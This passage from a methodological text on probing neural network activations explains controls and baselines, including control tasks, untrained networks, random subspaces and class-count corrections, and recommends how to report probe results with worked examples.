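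If parts of speech are equally easy to read from two models, the model that makes word identity easier to read will have higher control accuracy and so lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that easier access to word identity may similarly explain the higher accuracy of ELMo's first layer. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same set of activations. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity can come from either part-of-speech accuracy or control accuracy.

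### Arbitrary labels for positions

A control task needs to assign random labels to items that appear in both the training and the test data. Individual words do, but most sentences occur only once, so a probe that learned a random label for each sentence could not apply those labels to the test set. When a probe might be relying on position, the random labels can be assigned to positions instead of words.

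Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied activations from language models that reason step by step. They copied each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was then correct. A linear probe had to predict this outcome from the activation. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe could do well just by reading the position. Two controls test for this:

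- In the origin control, all activations at one position share a random label, drawn so that the overall success rate stays the same.
- In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its own success rate.

The scores below are AUROC, with chance at 0.5, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
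|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control is a memorisation test like Hewitt and Liang's, because a probe that could read every position exactly would get all the control's labels right. In the within-position control, position helps the probe only as much as it does with the real labels, so this control is the better baseline for claiming that the activations predict success better than their position alone does.

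Two tasks with similar raw scores can differ a lot on these controls. For Llama, the probe scored 0.879 on multistep arithmetic and 0.890 on a navigation task. The within-position control scored about 0.70 on arithmetic and 0.55 on navigation, so position could explain much more of the arithmetic score.

*Refit the Probe* also reports a different kind of selectivity control, which shuffles whole label sequences between inputs and so keeps the label frequencies at each position. A test input's new labels are unrelated to the training data, so memorising the training set cannot help. Control accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the position baseline on all three tasks. The control works as a permutation test, but it does not measure how well the probe could memorise recurring inputs.

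### Comparing with an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for studying neural networks can fail similarly by finding plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

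The proposed test works like the permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The researcher gives the network new random weights $B$ times, each time rerunning the whole procedure on the same inputs and true labels. If $b$ of the resulting scores are at least as high as the trained network's, then $p = (b+1)/(B+1)$. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.048. If the probe on the trained network uses ten principal components, the probes on the random networks should also use ten, recalculated for each network.

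*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, using 100 untrained networks with random weights. Probes for film-review sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish their scores from those of the untrained networks at any layer. An untrained network still gives different words different vectors, so the average over a review retains some information about which words it contains. Probes for part of speech beat the untrained networks only at the middle layers.

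Despite these results, the other layers may still contain the information. Word vectors already reveal much about part of speech, and some of this remains after passing through random layers. The test measures what training added, so it suits claims that a network learned a property but can be too strict for claims that a property is readable.

The researcher can also randomise only part of the network. A third experiment kept the trained word vectors of the language model Pythia-160M, randomised the layers above them, and predicted the coordinates of places from their names. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better, so they added something to what the word vectors contained.

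To compare probes with different numbers of classes, probe accuracy on an untrained network can replace the chance level in the usual correction. The next table applies this correction to Li and colleagues' linear-probe results for GPT-2.

| Task | Classes | Majority baseline | Untrained | Trained | Corrected for majority | Corrected for untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 12.6% | 38.8% | 89.6% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
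| Type of phrase | 30 | 35.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Type of named entity | 18 | 15.9% | 29.8% | 87.8% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Semantic role | 66 | 33.4% | 48.0% | 77.4% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 2 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.2% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The untrained network beats the majority baseline by 26 points on part of speech but only matches it on the two-class task. When the untrained network replaces the majority class as the baseline, part of speech loses its small lead over named entities. The 66-class task gains less from the untrained network than the 48-class task does, so class count alone does not determine how much a random network helps. Li and colleagues report only one score per task for the untrained network, so differences of a point or two could come from the particular random weights.

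*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a null. This has no effect on a linear probe on the full activation, because the probe can rotate its weights to match without changing the usual penalty on squared weights. But for a probe that reads a fixed subspace, rotating the activations has the same effect as choosing a random subspace of the same rank.

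### A two-class label in 16 dimensions

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses a matched random subspace to study whether the J-space component of a language model's activation shows who did what to whom, or only which concepts are present. The J-space component is the part of the activation that a few of the word directions from *Verbalizable Representations* can reproduce.

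To find the J-space component of an activation $h$, they choose the word direction that best matches $h$, subtract its contribution, and choose the direction that best matches what is left. At each step they refit the weights of all the directions chosen so far, and they stop after at most 16. The component is then a sparse sum,

$$h_J = \sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i v_{w_i}, \qquad a_i \ge 0,$$

where $v_{w_i}$ is the direction for the word $w_i$. Different activations generally use different words.

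The two-class probe classified a given person in sentences such as "The doctor treated the nurse" as the agent, who acts, or the patient, who is acted on. The 2,400 sentences covered three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger), with role and word order balanced. The probe read the full activation, the J-space component, the remainder after subtracting that component, or a random subspace of rank 16.

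One test trained and tested on the same pairs of people and read the last word-piece of the sentence. Another held out one pair at a time and read the word for the person in question. Each cell gives the accuracy for Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, in that order.

| What the probe reads | Same pairs, end of sentence | New pair, person's word |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.989 / 0.975 / 0.978 | 0.594 / 0.644 / 0.601 |
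| Remainder | 0.984 / 0.949 / 0.974 | 0.626 / 0.603 / 0.605 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 / 0.589 / 0.590 | 0.713 / 0.613 / 0.575 |
| J-space component | 0.587 / 0.573 / 0.574 | 0.524 / 0.514 / 0.510 |

Low rank alone could explain most of the drop from about 0.98 to 0.57 in the first test, because 16 random directions also score only about 0.59 to 0.64. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that J-space leaves out roles. It supports the narrower claim that the J-space component reveals no more about roles than 16 random directions do.

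Dawlah and colleagues also say that J-space scores below the random control. In the first test, the gap is only 1.6 points on both Gemma models. Five random subspaces on Gemma-3-12B differed by 1.7 points, apparently in a different test, so a gap of this size could depend on which random subspace was drawn. With new pairs, the random subspace leads by 19, 10 and 6.5 points, which is better evidence that J-space scores lower.

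For Qwen, the random subspace transfers to new pairs better than the full activation, with a score of 0.713 against 0.594. The subspace is part of the full activation, so it can't contain more information. But a probe on all 5,120 dimensions can more easily learn details of the training pairs that may not hold for new ones. A random subspace therefore limits overfitting as well as losing information, and its score reflects both effects.

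With many classes, a random control scores closer to chance, so a deficit relative to it is harder to detect. Suppose a random subspace brings two equally common classes close enough together that accuracy falls to 64%. With eleven classes, all as far apart as those two, the simplex formula gives about 19%, against a chance level of 9%. On the chance-corrected scale, the control scores 0.28 with two classes but 0.11 with eleven. A subspace that contains nothing about the property would score about 0, clearly below the two-class control but only slightly below the eleven-class one.

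### How accuracy can fall below chance

A third test held out one pair at a time and used activations from the end of the sentence. Scores were below the chance level of 0.5. J-space scored 0.320 on all three models, the full activation 0.283 and the remainder 0.281. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing setup because scores fell below chance for every source of activations, including the one that scored 0.989 within pairs. They do not identify a mechanism. The identical J-space score in three different models also suggests that the cause lies in the sentences or the way they were divided.

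Scores this low can arise when the data are balanced overall but not within each held-out group. Suppose each of three pairs of people has 100 agent and 100 patient sentences, and the activations encode only an irrelevant feature of the sentence.

| Pair | Agent sentences with the feature | Patient sentences with the feature | Accuracy when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 40% |
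| C | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| All | 150 | 150 | 37% on average |

Overall, the feature is equally common in both classes, so it does not predict role. But when pair C is held out, the training data contain 120 agent and 80 patient sentences with the feature, so the probe learns to predict "agent" when the feature is present. In pair C, that rule is correct for 30 agent sentences with the feature and 30 patient sentences without it, or 60 out of 200.

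The same thing happens for every pair. Let $D_g$ be the number of agent sentences with the feature minus the number of patient sentences with it in group $g$. If the differences add up to zero over all groups, the training groups must add up to $-D_g$. The probe then learns the relation in the wrong direction for the held-out group. With $n$ sentences per class in each group, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{|D_g|}{2n}.$$

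This may not have happened in the role experiment. Dawlah and colleagues balanced word order and sentence construction within every pair, so neither can produce the effect by itself, but associations with the particular nouns still could. A researcher can check for this by training a classifier on the suspected features alone, using the same held-out groups. If that classifier also scores below 50%, the design is at least partly responsible.

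A score of 0.32 should not count as worse than having no information, because the probe found a pattern that reversed in the held-out group. Chance-corrected accuracy would be −0.36, and averaging this with positive scores from other properties would be misleading.

### Is a fixed random basis a fair match?

Dawlah and colleagues drew the random subspace once per run but chose new word directions for each sentence. They consider this fair because both serve as a fixed way of reading the activation. However, the two are not exactly matched in dimension. Each sentence uses at most 16 word directions, but these vary between sentences, so the J-space components of all 2,400 sentences can together span far more than 16 dimensions, while the probe on the random subspace always has exactly 16.

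Choosing directions separately for each activation could favour J-space in two ways. The choice of words can itself carry information, and the chosen directions fit each activation as closely as possible. Dawlah and colleagues cite an estimate that J-space accounts for 6–7% of the variance in activations, whereas 16 random directions out of 5,120 would capture 0.3% on average. But the choice also has a disadvantage, because a direction that helps tell roles apart may be selected in one sentence and missing from the next, while a random subspace uses the same 16 directions every time.

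These effects work in opposite directions, so the size of the bias is unclear. A closer control would randomly rotate the whole set of word directions together, then run the same selection on each activation. The rotated directions would keep their angles to one another but lose their connection to words. Another option is to choose 16 word directions once, from the training data, and compare that fixed subspace with fixed random ones.

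Deleting directions instead of reading them raises similar problems. Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions from each activation and, as a control, ten random directions. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, deleting word directions at the person's word reduced the model's accuracy at naming the agent from 0.990 to 0.740. The role-specific loss, after subtracting the loss on a recall task, was 0.275 of the original margin, compared with 0.006 for random directions. The J-space component can therefore matter to this model even though a linear probe recovers little role information from it.

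The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. In Qwen, deleting the word directions disturbed the activations about five times as much as deleting random directions, even though both sets had the same rank. *Refit the Probe* addresses this mismatch for single directions by choosing random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. Deleting these had almost no effect on the networks tested, so variance alone could not explain the damage from deleting a probe's direction.

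### When the random control grows with K

A softmax probe for $K$ classes uses up to $K-1$ directions, so deleting everything it uses removes more of the activation when there are more classes. *Refit the Probe* deleted these directions layer by layer from pretrained models fine-tuned on its three tasks, and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Each loss below is a share of the model's accuracy above chance, measured at the layer where that loss was largest.

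| Model | Task | Directions deleted ($K-1$) | Largest loss, probe directions | Largest loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Parity | 1 | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Pythia-160M | S₃ | 5 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Pythia-160M | Dyck-2 | 10 | 46.4% | 12.9% |
| Mamba-130M | Parity | 1 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Mamba-130M | S₃ | 5 | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Mamba-130M | Dyck-2 | 10 | 54.0% | 16.3% |

In both models, the loss from deleting random directions grows with $K-1$. A 10% loss would be well above the random control for Parity but below the largest random loss for Dyck-2. In 22 of Mamba's 24 layers, deleting the Parity probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random one.

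The task changes along with $K$, so the number of directions may not be the only cause. In smaller four-layer networks, *Refit the Probe* deleted 32 random directions for each task. The transformer lost 3.8% on Dyck-2, 0.4% on S₃ and almost nothing on Parity. The LSTM lost 28% on Dyck-2 and nothing on the other two. Dyck-2 is therefore more sensitive to random deletion even when the number of deleted directions is the same.

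The number of dimensions deleted also matters, at least for Dyck-2. Deleting 100 of the transformer's 128 dimensions at random raised the loss from 3.8% to 59%. On Parity, deleting about 96 still caused a loss of only 0.1%. A random control from one task therefore can't be used for another task, even at the same rank.

Deleting all $K-1$ directions also fails to remove the property. *Refit the Probe* trained a new probe on the altered activations, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy because other directions carried the same information. Suppose, for example, that an activation stores a two-class label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the first probe reads only the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the label perfectly. A small loss after the deletion therefore does not show that the network can work without the property, even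 when deleting a random subspace of the same size causes an equally small loss.

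## Reporting a probe result so that others can compare it

Baselines, matched designs and controls help a reader only if the report includes their results. Several general reporting standards, described below, cover part of this information, but they were not written for probes and do not specify how to compare scores from probes with different numbers of classes.

### What existing standards ask for

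*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. This includes probing studies, which use a probe's accuracy as evidence for a claim about a network. The checklist covers the number of classes indirectly. Researchers report the frequency of each outcome and the number of examples of each class in every part of the data, so a reader can count the classes.

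Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to justify their choice of baselines and explain how they trained and tuned them, since a poorly tuned baseline makes any method compared with it look good. Their checklist doesn't specify a particular baseline, include a request for a chance level or cover comparisons between tasks with different class counts. Researchers could complete the whole checklist and still rank a two-class probe above an eleven-class one by raw accuracy. Authors and referees also decide for themselves which items are relevant.

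The machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML also have checklists, which ask authors to confirm that the paper includes training details, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Checklists may change what authors provide. About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended these materials but didn't require them, and more than 75% of papers included them.

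Neuroscientists call the same kind of analysis decoding. Nichols, Das and colleagues (2016) wrote guidance on it for the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI*, which the organization's members approved with 96% of the votes. Nichols and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what the model predicts and how common each outcome is. If the groups differ in size, researchers need an evaluation measure that suits unequal groups. These recommendations are not meant to be inflexible, but Nichols and colleagues suggest that researchers explain any departures from them.

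For interpretability research, the closest equivalent is a position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose recommendations are not binding. It recommends reporting uncertainty, comparisons with null models such as randomised networks or shuffled labels, and the scope of the claim. It makes no specific recommendation about class count.

Most checklists serve a single research community, according to *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The recommendations behind the *DOME Registry*, for example, are for supervised learning in biology. For now, researchers who want their probe results to be comparable need to report more than the general standards require.

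### What to report

| Report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Number of classes and the share of each | Taking 90% accuracy as strong when 90% of the examples have the same label |
| Source of the labels and agreement between labellers | Blaming the activations for errors in the labels |
| Examples per class in training and in testing | Mistaking a shortage of training data for a property that is hard to read |
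| How the data were split, and which examples stayed together | Mistaking recognition of a familiar document for recognition of the property |
| Probe type, penalty on large weights and tuning method | Crediting the layer with what a more flexible probe learned |
| Rank, source of the directions and reason for choosing that rank | Treating ten directions chosen with labels as equivalent to ten principal components |
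| Raw accuracy | Relying on a corrected score without being able to try another baseline |
| Name and value of the baseline | Assuming that "chance" means $1/K$ |
| One rescaled score, with its formula | Comparing scores that come from different scales |
| Accuracy for each class, or the confusion matrix | Assuming that the average describes every class |
| Uncertainty over test items and over seeds | Mistaking a lucky test set or training run for a real difference |
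| Every layer, rank and token position tried | Treating the best of many results as a single planned test |
| Controls and their scores | Mistaking memorisation, or the effect of rank, for information about the property |

When examples come in groups, researchers should report both the number of examples and the number of groups. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish individuals from rows of data, because one person may supply several rows. For a probe that uses 20,000 words from 300 documents, researchers should report both figures. All words from a document should also stay on the same side of the split.

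Balancing the classes can cause a less obvious leak. A researcher who copies rare examples before splitting the data may put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. Kapoor and colleagues cite an investigation that found overoptimistic results in 21 papers on premature birth, all of which had oversampled before splitting. The report should therefore state whether balancing came before or after the split.

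For methods such as principal component analysis, Nichols and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of components and how they chose it. They also ask which settings researchers tuned inside the cross-validation loop and which outside it, because tuning on the test data inflates the reported accuracy.

A plus-or-minus figure needs an explanation, because "86% ± 2" might mean the standard deviation over seeds, the standard error of the mean accuracy over seeds or a 95% interval over test items. These figures aren't interchangeable. With 25 seeds, a standard deviation of 2 points corresponds to a standard error of 0.4, and rerunning a probe on the same 200 test sentences doesn't show how much its accuracy would change with 200 new ones.

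It also helps to report an upper bound. Belinkov describes studies that compare a probe with human performance or with a separate model trained directly on the input. Chance correction treats 100% as the maximum, but label errors may make that unattainable. If they limit accuracy to 85% on one property and 99% on another, equal corrected scores do not mean that the probes are equally close to their limits.

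Ideally, researchers also publish a file with one row for each test item, containing the true label, the probe's score for every class and the item's group. Readers can then calculate any metric they prefer. A promise to share the file on request is less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers with such a promise, in which the investigators could not get the data for 93% of the papers.

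### The same result reported twice

Suppose a paper contains only this sentence:

> Layer 18 encodes tense better than topic (86% against 34%).

A reader cannot tell how many classes each probe had or whether 34% is a poor result. A fuller version of the same invented report might contain this table:

| | Tense | Topic, all classes | Topic, two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common classes | 2 | 11 | 2 (all 55 pairs) |
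| Training and test sentences per class | 400 and 100 | 400 and 100 | 400 and 100 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 34% | 80% on average |
| 95% interval over test sentences | 81–91% | 31–37% | 78–82% |
| Standard deviation over five seeds | 1.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Majority baseline | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Lowest and highest class or pair | 84% and 88% | 15% and 58% | 66% and 93% |
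| Accuracy from ten random directions | 61% | 14% | 58% |

A note under the table would give the remaining details. Each sentence comes from a different document. Two annotators agreed on 98% of the tense labels and 91% of the topic labels. The softmax probes read the first ten principal components, a rank fixed in advance, with penalties chosen by cross-validation on the training data. Of the 24 layers, layer 18 had the highest average accuracy on separate validation sentences, and an appendix plots the results for all 24.

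Two sentences can then replace the original claim:

> A linear probe on ten principal components of layer 18 separated the two tenses with 86% accuracy. Accuracy on the 55 pairs of topics averaged 80%, and 45 of those pairs scored lower than tense. The eleven-way topic score is not comparable with the two-way tense score, and neither result shows whether the model uses tense or topic.

Tense's lead over topic shrinks from 52 points to six when both probes choose between two classes. Tense still scores higher than most pairs of topics but lower than ten of them, so the claim that tense does better than topic was too broad. The corrected scores in the first two columns, 0.72 and 0.27, exaggerate the difference.

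The table includes the raw accuracy, so readers can also compare it with a stricter baseline, such as the accuracy of guessing from the verb's ending alone.

### A recent paper read against the list

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied whether a language model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted the later steps and let the model continue. The model could reach the correct answer without correcting the error (bypass), correct the error and reach the correct answer (self-correction), or carry the error through to a wrong answer (error propagation).

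One probe used the activations around the error to distinguish these three outcomes. Two others had two classes each, one separating bypass from the rest and the other separating error propagation from the rest. In a check with 5,000 examples, the three-class probe scored 74.3%, the bypass probe 80.1% and the error-propagation probe 87.5%.

The three-class score would tend to be the lowest even if all three distinctions were equally easy to read. If we merge two of the three classes, every correct answer stays correct and some wrong answers become correct. The three-class probe's answers would therefore score at least 74.3% on either two-class question, and its confusion matrix would give the exact figures.

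Jia and Mu also report that all probes beat the majority baseline by 13 to 29 points, but these margins cannot be combined with the accuracies from the 5,000-example check because the samples differ. The default sample of 2,000 examples was 67% bypass because of the order of the data file, so they drew another to match the proportions of the full dataset, which was 45% bypass, 27% self-correction and 28% error propagation.

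The proportions of this second sample are enough to work out its majority baselines, and they show how differently one margin can count:

| Probe | Majority baseline | Corrected score for a 13-point margin | Corrected score for a 29-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes | 45% | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Bypass or not | 55% | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Error propagation or not | 72% | 0.46 | impossible |

A perfect error-propagation probe would beat its baseline by only 28 points. Jia and Mu link the 29-point margin to the three-class probe, whose corrected score would then be about 0.53. The range doesn't show where the other two probes fall, so a reader can't put all three on one scale.

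For the default sample, the paper reports each probe's best accuracy across 42 layers. The three-class probe scored 75.3%, 8.1 points above the majority baseline, and the bypass probe scored 79.4%, 12.2 points above it. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.37, respectively. The plot of these results marks chance at 33% and 50%, although always answering "bypass" would score about 67% on both tasks.

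The error-propagation probe scored 86.2% on the same sample, but Jia and Mu do not give its margin alongside that figure. If error propagation made up 20% of the examples, the corrected score would be 0.31. If it made up 14%, always answering "no" would score 86%, and the probe would have almost no advantage.

AUROC is better than accuracy for comparing the two binary probes because its chance level is 0.5 for both. The best linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 for bypass and 0.78 for error propagation, whereas error propagation had the higher accuracy. Each AUROC is still the best of 42 layers, so the difference between them needs an uncertainty estimate.

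Differences in label quality also affect the comparison. Jia and Mu used a language model to judge the outcomes and checked 500 labels, including many disputed cases, against two human annotators. The annotators' consensus matched the paper's labels 96.2% of the time on whether an error had propagated, but only 76.0% when distinguishing all three outcomes. Most disagreements were about whether the model had corrected an error or ignored it, a distinction that matters for the three-class and bypass probes but not for the error-propagation probe.

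An earlier, rule-based set of labels had an even larger effect. On the same activations, the three-class probe scored 99.9% with those labels and 75.0% with the language model's labels. Jia and Mu explain that the rule-based labels depended on the type of error inserted, so the probe could succeed by recognising that type. A reader who knew nothing about the labels would have taken 99.9% as the better result.

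The paper supports comparisons between layers on one task much better, because the labels stay the same, every probe uses 128 principal components, and all continuations of a question stay in the same cross-validation fold. Comparing linear with nonlinear probes is harder. The linear probe gave the classes equal weight in training, but the description of the nonlinear probe includes no weighting. Since 67% of the sample is bypass, a difference in weighting could account for part of the nonlinear probe's lead of about 7 points on the three-class task.

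Other checks in the paper cover token position, sample size and grouping by question. To compare the three tasks, a reader would also need the class frequencies and a confusion matrix for each sample. The paper's main finding, that Gemma follows inserted errors more often on harder tasks, does not depend on this comparison.

### Wording the claim

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Above chance" | A score that beats a named guesser by more than luck explains, allowing for the number of layers tried |
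| "More accurate than position alone" | A lead over a position baseline on the same test items |
| "More decodable than from random directions" | A lead over many random subspaces of the same rank |
| "More decodable after training" | A lead over several untrained networks, with the same procedure for each |
| "More decodable at layer 18 than at layer 6" | The same labels, test items and rank, with uncertainty for the difference |
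| "Tense is more decodable than topic" | Equal class counts, ranks and examples per class, and a lead that is large compared with the spread between sets of topics and holds at several ranks |

Papers that report above-chance accuracy should also give the margin over chance, because with 10,000 test items and two equally common classes, even 51% accuracy is significantly above chance at the 5% level.

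A report that calls a property "decodable" should name the kind of probe, the layer and the subspace, because changing any of these may change the result. Belinkov notes that many studies describe successful probes with words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. "Encoded" is also vague, since readers may take it to mean anything from "a linear rule can find the property" to "the network relies on the property".

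A high score also doesn't show that a network learned a property because its task required it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which every example had the same value for a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

The words "computes" and "uses" are appropriate only for intervention results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives inferring computation from decodability as an example of a mismatch between a study's measurements and its claims. When a probe scores low, it is safer to write "a linear probe did not beat the baseline at layer 18" than "layer 18 does not contain tense".

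If a study has only a two-class accuracy for tense and an eleven-class accuracy for topic, it should report each with its baseline and not claim that one is more decodable than the other. If it has matched comparisons for only a few hand-picked pairs of topics, any claim based on them should name those pairs.
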